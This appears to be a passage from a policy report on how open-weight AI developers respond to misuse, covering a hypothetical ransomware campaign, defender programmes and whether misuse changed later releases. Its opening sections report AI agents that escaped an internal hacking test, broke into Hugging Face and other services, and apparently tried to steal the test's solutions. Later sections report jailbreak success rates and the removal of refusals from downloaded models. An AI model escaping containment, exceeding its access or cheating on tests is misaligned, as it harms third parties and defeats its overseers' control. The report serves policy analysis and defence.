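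If these methods did work, users would give up much of what makes open weights attractive. Under the permission scheme in *OML*, they could not run the model offline, and the owner would know how often they used it even if the codes hid what they asked. The owner could refuse a competitor or a critic, and every copy would stop working if the owner went out of business. Cheng and colleagues compare their ideal release to a compiled program, which people can run without seeing how it works, so outside researchers would lose much of their ability to inspect and retrain the model. Hugging Face's staff, who used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack on their own systems, would have needed Z.ai's approval for each request. If one authorised user extracted the unprotected weights and posted them online, abusers could use that copy freely while everyone else still had to ask permission.

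## What a developer can do once serious misuse is found

An AI agent began breaking into Hugging Face's systems early on 9 July 2026 and continued for four and a half days. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whether the agent ran on a hosted model that someone had tricked or on an unrestricted open-weight one. OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July that the agent had been running on OpenAI's own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, which had escaped from an internal test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives a timeline of the attack. The company concludes that the agent was trying to cheat by stealing the test's solutions, according to the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

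OpenAI could respond directly because it controlled the models. It deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. It could also trace the models' actions, which included using four accounts on other companies' services, and it has been notifying those companies. The models had reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, which OpenAI reported to the software's vendor.

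This was an accident in testing, not misuse by a customer, but it shows how much a developer's response depends on control of the model. Once a model has been downloaded, its developer has to rely mostly on other people to act.

### Seven actions and what they need

The times in this table are rough estimates for a developer that already knows whom to contact.

| Action | What it needs | How fast it can work | Whom it reaches | Use by an open-weight developer |
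|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling authorities and likely victims | Evidence of the crime; some way to identify targets | Hours to send a warning; longer for anyone to act on it | Investigators, and targets not yet attacked | No well-documented case for a downloaded model |
| Alerting companies that run the model | A list of those companies; a way to recognise the derivative | Hours to days | Attackers who use a hosted copy | No well-documented case |
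| Sharing signs of misuse with other developers | Contacts and an agreed format | Hours if a network exists, otherwise weeks | Developers and security companies | NVIDIA has helped to draft a scheme |
| Giving defenders tools or early access | A tool or model that is ready before the attack | Months of preparation, then immediate | Organisations that enrol or install it | Meta's defender programme; Z.ai's early access to GLM-5.3 |
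| Publishing a detector | Samples, or a watermark planted before release | Days to months | Whoever installs it | Meta's audio detectors |
| Suing or ending a licence | A named person and a breach of terms or law | Weeks for a threat, years for a judgment | People with a known identity and something to lose | Meta's copyright notices over leaked weights; no well-documented suit over misuse |
| Updating the risk assessment | A link between the incident and the model | Days to weeks | Regulators, and companies choosing a model | Meta has promised this for frontier models |

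Authorities have powers that companies lack, such as seizing servers, and can sometimes restrict a model. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the Trump administration used export controls in June 2026 to block the distribution of two Anthropic models after hearing that someone had bypassed their safeguards. A similar order against a published model could stop new official downloads but not the use of existing copies.

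An open-weight developer can also give the police less information. A company that hosts its model can hand over account names, payment details and the attackers' requests. The developer of a downloaded model can explain what the model can do and which public derivative it resembles, but the victim will usually have better evidence. Hugging Face reported its own breach to law enforcement.

Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers can cut off every customer's access to a dangerous derivative at once. Because they hold the model files, they can compare them with a copy that investigators found in an attack. These measures don't stop a gang that runs the model on a rented machine, because the company renting out the machine may see only a customer with a heavy workload.

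Other developers can use signs of misuse in ways the original developer cannot. If a gang has written distinctive instructions for a model stripped of its safeguards, a company with a hosted service can search its own logs for the same text and may find the gang's accounts. But developers have no common way to exchange such information. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes reporting channels that even experienced researchers struggle to find, with different forms and rules on what recipients may share. Someone who reports a flaw to one developer has to start again with the next. The initiative built a shared reporting channel.

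Detectors help most when the harm is a recognisable kind of content. A phone company can use a detector of artificial speech to spot a scam call. There is no close equivalent for ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Security software identifies malicious programs by what they do, so it matters little whether a person or a model wrote them. A developer would probably help more by giving security companies samples of the attack code its model produces when its refusals are removed.

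Legal action is slow and needs a defendant. Ransomware gangs hide their identities, and the person who uploaded a modified model may have complied with a permissive licence. Prosecutors may not bring charges even when it is known who ran the model. In August, the security expert Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under US computer crime law.

A developer can publish a revised risk assessment to warn people who are still choosing a model. This does not slow an attacker, and a carelessly written assessment could draw attention to the model's abilities.

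### A ransomware campaign, hour by hour

In this invented example, people have downloaded a developer's language model a million times. Someone removes its refusals and uploads a compressed copy. A gang builds that copy into a program that breaks into company networks, selects valuable files and writes ransom notes, attacking ten organisations a day. At nine on a Monday morning, a security company finds the model file on one of the gang's rented servers and writes to the developer.

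For comparison, suppose that an otherwise identical gang sends its requests to a hosted model instead.

**By 10:00 on Monday**, the hosted developer has found the gang's access key in the program, disabled the account and saved its records, which stops the program from working. The gang's copy of the open-weight model keeps running whether or not its developer has seen the message. If that developer published an address for incidents and has staff on duty, they can obtain the file and begin comparing it with public derivatives. If the message went to a general inbox or a model's discussion page, the morning may pass before anyone notices it.

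**By 15:00**, the hosted developer has searched its logs for the same instructions and found three more accounts. The requests name 60 companies that the gang was preparing to attack, so staff give the list to the police and start calling the companies. The open-weight developer has traced the file to a page on a model hub. It asks the hub to take the page down, alerts the dozen companies it knows are running its models, and contacts the police. It has no log of requests to search, but the security company has found 20 of the 60 names on the server. The other 40 companies get no direct warning, and at ten a day the gang can attack all 40 in four days.

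By Tuesday morning, the hosted developer has added a filter that blocks similar requests from every customer. The open-weight developer publishes the file's checksum and the gang's instructions to the model, and security companies begin searching for both. The gang can defeat the checksum by compressing the model again, and can avoid a match on the instructions by rewriting them, which takes only slightly more work. The most useful warning of the day may be about how the gang gets into networks. If the security company works that out, potential victims can close that route whether the gang uses open or hosted AI.

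By Thursday, the hosted developer has written to the customers whose accounts the gang had stolen. The open-weight developer may have email addresses from an access form, but it can't tell which of the million downloads, if any, led to the gang's copy. Nearly everyone on its list is innocent and has nothing to fix, so a mass warning would protect few people.

**At the end of the first week**, the hosted developer's advantage starts to shrink. The gang using its model has opened new accounts with stolen cards or moved to an open-weight model, which nobody can switch off. If rebuilding took five days, disabling the accounts delayed or prevented about 50 attacks. That's a substantial benefit, but the gang is working again. The gang using the open-weight developer's model has kept working throughout, except where somebody seized a server or blocked an attack.

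**In the second and third weeks**, both developers investigate how much the model contributed. The open-weight developer removes the refusals from its own copy, then tests that copy and other public models on the gang's tasks. If several perform equally well, the gang could easily replace this model, so helping victims matters more than tracking down copies of it. If only this model performs well, the developer has a stronger reason to withdraw its official copy and to warn other companies before they release something similar. It publishes a revised risk assessment in either case.

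In the second month, the hosted developer switches all its customers to a corrected model in one evening. The open-weight developer also publishes a correction, which honest users may install, but the gang will ignore it. If the police identify a member of the gang, the open-weight developer can sue, but copies that the gang has sold or given to other criminals remain in use.

The open-weight developer could have avoided some of these delays by publishing a contact address, keeping someone on duty and maintaining a list of the companies that run its models, none of which requires new technology. It could also have agreed with a security company beforehand on what each would send the other. With this preparation, it would still have no list of victims, and the gang would still have a working copy of the model on its machine.

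### Whether anyone has agreed to an ecosystem-wide response

In their framework for Z.ai and Concordia AI, Tse and colleagues call for "ecosystem-level responses" when a published model turns out to pose an unacceptable risk. They judge risk by where people deploy a model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society can withstand the harm, which helps explain what such responses could mean. The risk is unacceptable when the danger from the model's deployment, users and capabilities outpaces society's ability to cope.

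A published model can therefore become unacceptable even if its weights don't change. For example, someone might release a free program that connects the model to hacking tools, so that people with little skill can carry out attacks that once required a professional team. Hubs could then make it harder for newcomers to get the model, and everyone else could try to improve society's defences, for instance by fixing the software that these attacks target. If they do this well enough, the model could become acceptable again.

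A response to serious misuse would need hubs and hosting companies to restrict access and watch for misuse, security companies to distribute warnings, authorities to investigate, and other developers to check whether their own models pose the same danger.

No hub, hosting company or security firm has signed the framework or agreed in it to do any of this. All its listed contributors work for Concordia AI or Z.ai. Hugging Face can remove a model but has no duty to do so when Z.ai asks. Tse and colleagues also treat responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question. They cite TC260, a Chinese cybersecurity standards body that calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, and other proposals under which each developer would prepare its own emergency plan. Such a plan at Z.ai would help in the first hours of the ransomware case but would not oblige anyone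 else to respond.

Politics could make cooperation harder. Schneier suggests that if the agent that attacked Hugging Face had been a Chinese company's model, the attack would have caused an international crisis. A Chinese developer that discovered one of its models was involved in an attack on American hospitals might hesitate to call the American authorities, who might not trust its account. It would be easier to agree on contacts and on what evidence to share before such an attack than during one.

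### What the programmes for defenders have delivered

Meta started its Llama Defenders Program in April 2025. Meta's *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025) describes a mix of open, early-access and closed tools for selected partners. One tool, which Meta put on GitHub, labels sensitive documents so that a company can keep them out of an AI system. Two others detect AI-generated speech and audio watermarks to help organisations catch scams and fraud. Meta was working with ZenDesk, Bell Canada and AT&T to build these detectors into the companies' systems.

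Meta also announced tests of how well AI performs defensive work. One of them, AutoPatchBench, measures whether a model can repair security flaws in code before anyone exploits them. Later that year, CrowdStrike (2025) and Meta introduced another set of tests, CyberSOCEval. It tests models on the daily work of security teams, who must pick out real attacks from many alerts.

These are real products, and a security team can use the tests to choose a model from Meta or any other developer. But they help teams prepare for attacks in general. Meta did not promise in the announcement to warn its partners if a Llama derivative turned up in a criminal campaign, and in the ransomware example they would want that warning.

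Thinking Machines has so far delivered less to defenders but promised more. It wants to give them early access to its models so that they can find and repair weaknesses, and to let vetted defenders train the models further. In July 2026 it said it would "shortly" launch grants for safety work. Before publishing Inkling, it gave four outside organisations early access to test the model for dangerous behaviour. This testing helps a developer decide whether to release a model, but it does not by itself give hospitals or software companies time to prepare.

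Z.ai came closer to giving defenders a head start with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings before Z.ai widened access and published the weights. Tse and colleagues cite a release statement dated 14 August 2026, eleven days before the weights appeared. If the partners started around then, they had time to find some flaws but not to get every affected organisation to install the fixes.

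The broadest effort is the Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA and its partners launched on 27 July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face breach. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, the alliance aims to give defenders open tools that they can inspect and run themselves. Its founding members include Hugging Face, Mistral, Thinking Machines, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. Muncaster (2026) discusses who is absent in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. Meta, Alibaba, Google and OpenAI are not founding members, and neither is Z.ai, although NVIDIA uses Hugging Face's experience with a Z.ai model as its main example of why the alliance is needed.

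Its members have released a good deal of software. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists programs that search code for flaws, record what AI agents did and limit what they can reach. Mistral published Shieldstral, an open-weight model that classifies content for safety, on 4 August, the day of that announcement. Cisco has released two small models that help locate known vulnerabilities in code. Most of these tools protect organisations that run AI agents. They could also help a company resist a criminal's agent, but they do not stop the criminal from running one.

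A developer that has found misuse could use the alliance's proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which organisations would report AI incidents and near misses confidentially, warn those affected and look for recurring failures. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares it with NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems. SAFE could also publish detection rules and tests for others to reuse. It would be governed independently so that no single company controls the findings.

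SAFE would require participants to disclose certain agent mishaps and preserve detailed records, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that the proposed deadlines include 72 hours for notifying customers. These are firmer than anything in most safety frameworks. But SAFE was a draft when the Linux Foundation published it in August, and the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed it as a request for comments in September.

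SAFE is also better suited to incidents in which a company's own agent misbehaves, because the company has the records and knows whom to notify. In the ransomware case, the gang has the records and won't report itself, so the exchange would depend on a victim or a security company sending in the model file. If the open-weight developer had joined the exchange, it could then learn of the attack sooner and warn others through the same channel.

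### Whether open weights speed the response

While responding to the July breach, Hugging Face's staff were able to switch to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 when hosted models refused their requests. The model had already been available for about a month, so Z.ai didn't have to do anything at the time.

Staff recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions from logs they had retrieved from an outside server that the agent had used as its base. The agent had split up and encrypted many of its commands, but staff deciphered most of them with GLM-5.2 and other open-weight models. They also used AI to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the agent had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They concluded that the only customer content the agent had reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the test it was trying to cheat on.

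Hugging Face says this took hours when it would usually have taken days. The estimate is the company's own, and its business depends on open models, but the advantage is plausible. Forlini quotes its chief executive, Clem Delangue, saying that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". NVIDIA credits GLM-5.2 with helping to contain the intrusion, while Hugging Face's disclosure describes the model's role as forensic analysis. Knowing which credentials the agent had touched would also have helped staff shut it out, though.

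Defenders vetted in advance could get some of the same speed from hosted models. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the breach. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes OpenAI's wider plan to supply its models through established security companies. This could spare approved defenders from refusals, but they might have to send stolen passwords and private logs to another company. They would also have to enrol before an attack, so a small organisation that had never heard of the programme would be no better off during its first breach.

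Attackers also benefit from not needing permission. Thinking Machines accepts that the abilities defenders use to find and repair flaws could help criminals attack large numbers of unrepaired systems. Forlini reports that the security company Sysdig documented what it called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack in July 2026, and soon afterwards a version aimed at companies' trained AI models. Forlini does not report which model ran the first attack, so the case shows what criminals can now do with AI but not how much open weights helped them. The Hugging Face breach does not show this either, because the attacking models belonged to a closed developer that had reduced their refusals for a test.

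The argument that defenders benefit from open models is strongest when a model is already public. Criminals can get GLM-5.2 whatever Hugging Face does, so its staff would gain nothing by refusing to use the model. But publishing a new, more capable model gives criminals and defenders its capabilities on the same day. A criminal needs only one organisation that has not fixed a flaw, while defenders have to find the flaw, write a fix and persuade everyone to install it. That favours giving defenders access before the public, as Z.ai did.

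Hugging Face drew a more modest lesson from the breach than NVIDIA did. It advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident, and said the breach was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Organisations can follow that advice with existing models, without waiting for stronger ones to be published.

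## Whether misuse of one release has changed the next

The fourth premise behind post-release commitments is that a developer can build its next model differently, even if it can do little about the copies of a model that people already have. In one way this is the easiest premise to satisfy, because the developer doesn't need a hub, a hosting company or the police to agree. It chooses the training data, writes the licence and decides whether to publish the weights at all.

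Outsiders can't easily tell whether misuse of one release changed the next. Developers change many things between releases, so a later model may be safer for reasons unrelated to misuse of the earlier one.

### What would count as proof

A strict test has four conditions:

1. People misused the earlier model, and somebody recorded it.
2. The developer knew about the misuse before it settled the design or terms of the later release.
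3. The later release changed in a way that matches the misuse.
4. The developer gave the misuse as its reason, or no other explanation fits the change better.

In an invented example, criminals use a downloadable speech model to imitate people's grandchildren on the phone. Police publish the cases in March. In September the developer releases a version that can speak only in twenty built-in voices, and explains that it removed voice copying because of the frauds. This example meets all four conditions. If the new version had instead become better at refusing questions about explosives, the example would have failed the third.

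The fourth condition matters because a change is weak evidence if the developer would probably have made it anyway. Suppose an outsider gives even odds that misuse influenced a developer's decision. If it did, the developer would add a filter 95% of the time. If it didn't, the developer would still add one 80% of the time, because its customers want one. Seeing the filter then raises the probability that misuse influenced the decision from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. If the developer would add a filter only 10% of the time without that influence, the probability rises to about 90%.

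A developer may be cautious about a release because of its own tests, rather than because an earlier model was misused. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, it retrained the model as an attacker might and measured how dangerous it became. It could have done this without knowing of any misuse. Such tests can make models safer even if nobody monitors them after release, so they don't show that monitoring is worthwhile. But a developer may also choose its tests because of what criminals did with an earlier model, which would count as learning from misuse if the developer said so.

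### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stable Diffusion is the closest example of misuse of one release changing the next. Stability AI released the image generator's weights on 22 August 2022, after developing it with university researchers and Runway. The training images came from LAION-5B, an index of online images that included pornography. Stability supplied a filter that blacked out explicit images, but users could disable it by editing the program.

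TechCrunch reported that month that 4chan users were already making nude pictures of celebrities with the model. In September Anna Eshoo, a member of the US Congress, complained to White House officials that people had used it to make pornography of real people and pictures of violently beaten Asian women.

Stability knew about the misuse. In October its chief information officer, Daniel Jeffries, said publicly that the company had been slow to release version 1.5 because regulators and the public had told it to do more to stop people using the model illegally or to hurt others. Runway had just published version 1.5 itself, so Stability's caution did not determine when people got the model.

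Stability did control version 2.0, which it released on 24 November. It trained the model from scratch on LAION pictures, after removing those that a classifier gave a probability above 0.1 of being unsafe, which mostly means pornographic. A model trained on few explicit pictures is bad at making them. Unlike the earlier filter, this limitation is part of the weights, so anyone who wants to undo it has to train the model further on explicit material.

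The Verge reported that Emad Mostaque, Stability's chief executive, told users an open model could not include both children and explicit material. Someone could combine the two to make child abuse images.

The first three conditions are met, but the fourth is less certain, because Mostaque described a danger without pointing to particular cases, and Jeffries referred to public pressure. Stability had also announced $101 million of investment in October and had good reason to look respectable to corporate customers. But a company concerned only with those customers could have filtered its own hosted service and left the downloadable model alone. Stability instead made the downloadable model worse at what people had been misusing it for, even though many users were bound to dislike that. Misuse was therefore probably a substantial part of the reason for the change.

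Users complained that version 2.0 was worse at drawing people, would not produce nudes and no longer imitated well-known artists. The last change happened because Stability had replaced the component that interprets the user's words, and the new one recognised fewer artists' names. An outsider who judged only by the third condition would have wrongly concluded that Stability was responding to artists who had objected to the first version.

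Version 2.1 followed on 7 December, thirteen days after 2.0. Stability trained version 2.0 for another 55,000 steps with the old limit of 0.1, then for 155,000 steps with a limit of 0.98. The filter now allowed a picture that the classifier scored at 0.5, perhaps of a swimmer or a classical nude. Stability said that it had listened to its users and that the strict filter had removed too many ordinary pictures of people. It said the looser filter still removed adult content.

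The link between user feedback and the next release is clearer for this second change than the link to misuse was for the first. Users complained, Stability knew, and it changed the next release to match, giving the complaints as its reason. Developers of open-weight models can therefore learn quickly from what happens after release and say so publicly. Here, though, the complaints led Stability to partly reverse a change it had probably made in response to misuse. Many people never adopted either version and stayed with version 1.5.

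### Stability's later commitments and licences

Stanford researchers found abuse images in LAION-5B, with more than 3,000 suspected entries, a year after version 2.0 came out, so the finding can't explain the filter. It also concerned a fault in the training data rather than misuse by people who had downloaded the model, though the two are connected because a generator trained on such images may be better at imitating them.

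In April 2024 Stability signed child-safety principles drawn up by two nonprofits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human. Signatories promised, among other things, to look for abuse material in their training data and remove it. That promise directly addresses the problem Stanford found. But OpenAI, Google, Meta and several others also signed, including companies with little connection to LAION, so the finding about Stable Diffusion may have been only one of Stability's reasons for signing. Stability had already been filtering its data since 2022.

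Stability's licence changes are even weaker evidence that misuse of one release changed the next. The licence for the first version of Stable Diffusion already banned illegal uses and harm to children, before anyone had misused the public model. A change in 2024 followed a dispute about money. When Stability released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium that June, the free licence did not allow commercial use. Users objected, and in July the company made the model free for businesses with less than $1 million in annual revenue.

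A year later Stability extended its acceptable use policy to ban sexually explicit content generally, effective 31 July 2025. The ban could be a response to years of documented misuse, but it also came soon after the US Take It Down Act, in a summer when payment companies were forcing image sites to drop sexual content. Stability may therefore have been responding mainly to how others reacted to the misuse. The new policy could not change the terms for people who already had version 1.5, and people making abusive images at home are unlikely to read it.

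### Meta after the LLaMA leak and ChatBIT

Meta meant LLaMA only for approved researchers, but the model leaked. In June 2023, two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the risk of fraud, malware and harassment, and the company had to answer them.

In July Meta released Llama 2 to almost anyone who accepted its licence, including businesses. Llama 2 was much easier to get than the first LLaMA, so the leak does not seem to have convinced Meta that it needed tighter control. Llama 2 included chat versions that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, which the first LLaMA lacked. But the first LLaMA was not a chatbot, and by the middle of 2023 any large company releasing one was expected to train it that way, so the training may not have been a response to the leak. The leak may still have influenced the release by persuading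 Meta that wide access did little harm, though Meta published no study of what people had done with the leaked copies.

The reports of Chinese military use in November 2024 are a clearer test, because Meta publicly acknowledged them and called the use unauthorised. Its next models, Llama 3.3 in December and Llama 4 in April 2025, again had downloadable weights and a written ban on military use. The same measure had failed to stop the developers of ChatBIT. Meta did announce a policy change three days after the Reuters story, but it was to let American national security agencies and contractors use Llama.

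It isn't obvious what change to later releases would have addressed this misuse. If Meta had checked each downloader's identity, most researchers at a military academy could still have got a copy elsewhere. Meta could hardly have removed general reasoning from a language model to keep an army from using it, and ChatBIT's makers had added the military material themselves. Meta could reasonably have decided to change nothing, in which case the discovery had no effect on later releases.

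### Why Muse Spark was first closed

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* announced a new family of models on 8 April 2026. The first, Muse Spark, ran only on Meta's servers. Some readers may infer, perhaps wrongly, that this was a late reaction to the misuse of Llama.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, supports a different explanation. Meta's testers could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would materially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, so they rated it "high risk" in that area. On one set of tasks representing bottlenecks in making chemical weapons, it scored 66.7, while the three open-weight models Meta compared it with scored 53.3, 0 and 0. Meta then added safeguards and judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower.

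Some of those safeguards work only if Meta runs the model. Meta trained Muse Spark to refuse dangerous requests, and the weights would keep that training until someone removed it. But Meta also relied on systems that detect persistent malicious use and track suspicious users over time, and it can't run these on other people's computers. Refusals alone would have been a weak defence. In Meta's tests, attackers who adapted over several turns of conversation got past the model's content rules 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

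These results gave Meta a good reason to keep the weights private, although its summary of the launch decision covers only the release inside Meta AI, not publication of the weights. If the results were the reason, Meta was being cautious because of tests. It cites no misuse of Llama in the summary.

Meta also had commercial reasons for the decision. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026) says Meta had spent heavily on its new Superintelligence Labs and was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell access to closed models. Zuckerberg had already written in July 2025 that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open source. Either safety or competition could therefore explain the decision, even if reports of misuse played no part in it.

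### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, the small model that its framework does not cover. In an essay published the same day, according to Nolan, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models should be the best in the world, ahead of Chinese ones from DeepSeek and Moonshot. He asked the US government to remove obstacles for American developers. Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

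Meta kept the promise 66 days later. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release on 15 October under a new name, and the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the model is Muse Spark 1.2. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them at a time. People can download it from Hugging Face and three cloud companies.

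Meta gave much the same reasons as in August. It wants everyone to have access to the best models and the freedom to run them at home, and it says open releases help safety research across the field. On the risks, it wrote that open weights "carry their own considerations" and that it had therefore given the model additional safety training. It did not mention any earlier misuse.

The additional training is a real change between a hosted model and an open one, and a developer might make it after watching people strip the refusals from Llama. But Meta would have had the same reason even if nobody had done that, because laboratory research had shown that further training removes refusals. Stronger refusals also help less against a determined attacker than the announcement might suggest. Tse and colleagues point out that few people have the computing power and expertise to retrain the largest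 models. Once one capable team has stripped the refusals from such a model and uploaded the result, however, ordinary users can download it without any special skill.

Meta's testers had rated the first Muse Spark as high risk without safeguards, and its framework requires them to assume that attackers can retrain an open model. In its October announcement, Meta says Muse Spark Open met the thresholds for release, refers readers to the model card for details and promises a full evaluation report soon. The announcement doesn't explain what changed after April, including whether the newer model is less dangerous without safeguards or whether Meta thinks the new safeguards are harder to remove.

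Meta had also run the model as a hosted service for at least two months before publishing it. It could have watched for misuse during that time and trained the open version to resist what it found, as Thinking Machines recommends. Meta didn't say in the announcement that it had done this, but if it did, this would be the best example of the fourth premise among these cases.

Competition explains the timing better. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta had already released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, on the Monday of the week it released Muse Spark Open's weights. Meta could give away the older model, gain influence over the developers who build on it, and still sell a better one. It also used its own Muse Model License, which lets many developers use the model for free but limits commercial use. Muse Glimmer's Apache licence has no such limits. The stricter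 terms may help Meta in a dispute with someone who misuses the model, but the announcement presents them as commercial terms.

### GLM-5.2 and the decision to delay GLM-5.3

Z.ai made a more visible change. It published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Nine days later, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers feared the model would make advanced hacking much cheaper, and that hackers were discussing on forums how to misuse it.

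Two governments then tested GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it about as capable in cybersecurity as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI called the model's safeguards mixed, and they allowed it to help develop exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model four to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

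On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled settings. It said it had added several layers of protection, including training the model to refuse malicious tasks and systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed that no Chinese developer had publicly delayed weights on safety grounds before. Concordia later co-wrote the open-weight framework with Z.ai, so it isn't a neutral observer, but nobody seems to have named an earlier case.

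The changes from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 match the concerns about GLM-5.2 fairly well. Z.ai must have known about those concerns, which appeared in the press and in a published government assessment. The evidence is weakest for the first condition, misuse of the earlier release, because it shows criminals discussing the model rather than a documented attack that used it.

Z.ai's stated reason also concerned the new model. According to Axios, the company said it needed more time for tests and safeguards because GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* lists the model's test results. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. It was clearly behind at building attacks, completing 130 tasks to Mythos 5's 247 in a six-hour test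 called ExploitGym. Z.ai also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that the model had found in 269 open-source projects.

Z.ai had partly created the problem it was being careful about. eWeek describes the model's hacking ability as emerging during the later stages of training, but Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately had the model practise cyber tasks. If Z.ai had concluded from GLM-5.2 that an open model should be less useful to hackers, it could have left that practice out, though it would have given up a valuable tool for defenders and a selling point.

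Two influences other than misuse could explain the delay. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April, which gave other developers a precedent to follow. Investors were also watching Z.ai closely. Its shares had risen more than 2,000% between its listing in January and late June, according to KrASIA. Announcing that a model is too powerful to release immediately gets a developer publicity as well as time, although Z.ai's shares fell 3.6% on the day of the announcement.

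Z.ai delayed the release only briefly, publishing the weights eleven days after the announcement. The systems for screening requests and monitoring work could not restrict anyone who downloaded the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

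### Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3

A month later, researchers at Anthropic published the most detailed outside test of the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards in place.

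*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic had GLM-5.3 try 410 times to turn known bugs in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into complete exploits. It succeeded 50 times (12%). Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release generally, succeeded 56 times (14%). If the attempts were independent, chance could easily produce a difference of six (z ≈ 0.6). But they may not have been independent, because attempts at the same bug tend to succeed or fail together.

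In a harder test with 100 tasks, the models had to take full control of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on none. Between June and August, Z.ai had gained an ability that its previous open model lacked. A researcher also had GLM-5.3 search for bugs in a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several unknown bugs and used them together to build a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

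An attacker who has the weights can keep trying, so their overall chance of success may be higher than 12%. If each attempt independently had a 12% chance of working, ten attempts would produce at least one working exploit with probability 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. But attempts at a bug that is beyond the model will keep failing, so the true figure for any one bug may be nearly 0 or nearly 100%. An exploit for a known bug is also useful only against people who have not installed the fix.

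Anthropic sells competing models and favours restricted access, so it had an interest in the result. But twelve days earlier CAISI had independently judged GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity, and Anthropic reported a figure that makes its own restricted model look hardly better than a free one. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

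By 30 September people were already sharing modified, unrestricted copies, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), an automated French news digest. It adds that GLM-5.3 Flash, a lighter version, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's own prices. Vonk puts the cost of removing the full model's refusals at about $1,200. One derivative that its uploader advertised for offensive operations was gone from Hugging Face by early October, but other derivatives remained.

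*GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the six weeks since its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of public attributions is relevant evidence, but investigators can rarely tell which model wrote a piece of attack code, and six weeks is a short time for a victim to discover a break-in, investigate it and publish the result.

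No successor to GLM-5.3 has been documented yet, so there is no later release to show whether Z.ai learned anything from Anthropic's findings or the derivatives. The nearest substitute is the framework that Z.ai staff wrote with Concordia after the release. Tse and colleagues recommend there that monitoring after release should guide the development of the next generation of models, which is almost the same as the fourth premise. They also describe the methods for such monitoring as underdeveloped. They present GLM-5.3's staged release as an example of good practice but don't discuss the stripped copies that followed it or what Z.ai would do differently next time.

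### Verdicts

| Later decision | Earlier misuse on record | What changed | Reason the developer gave | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
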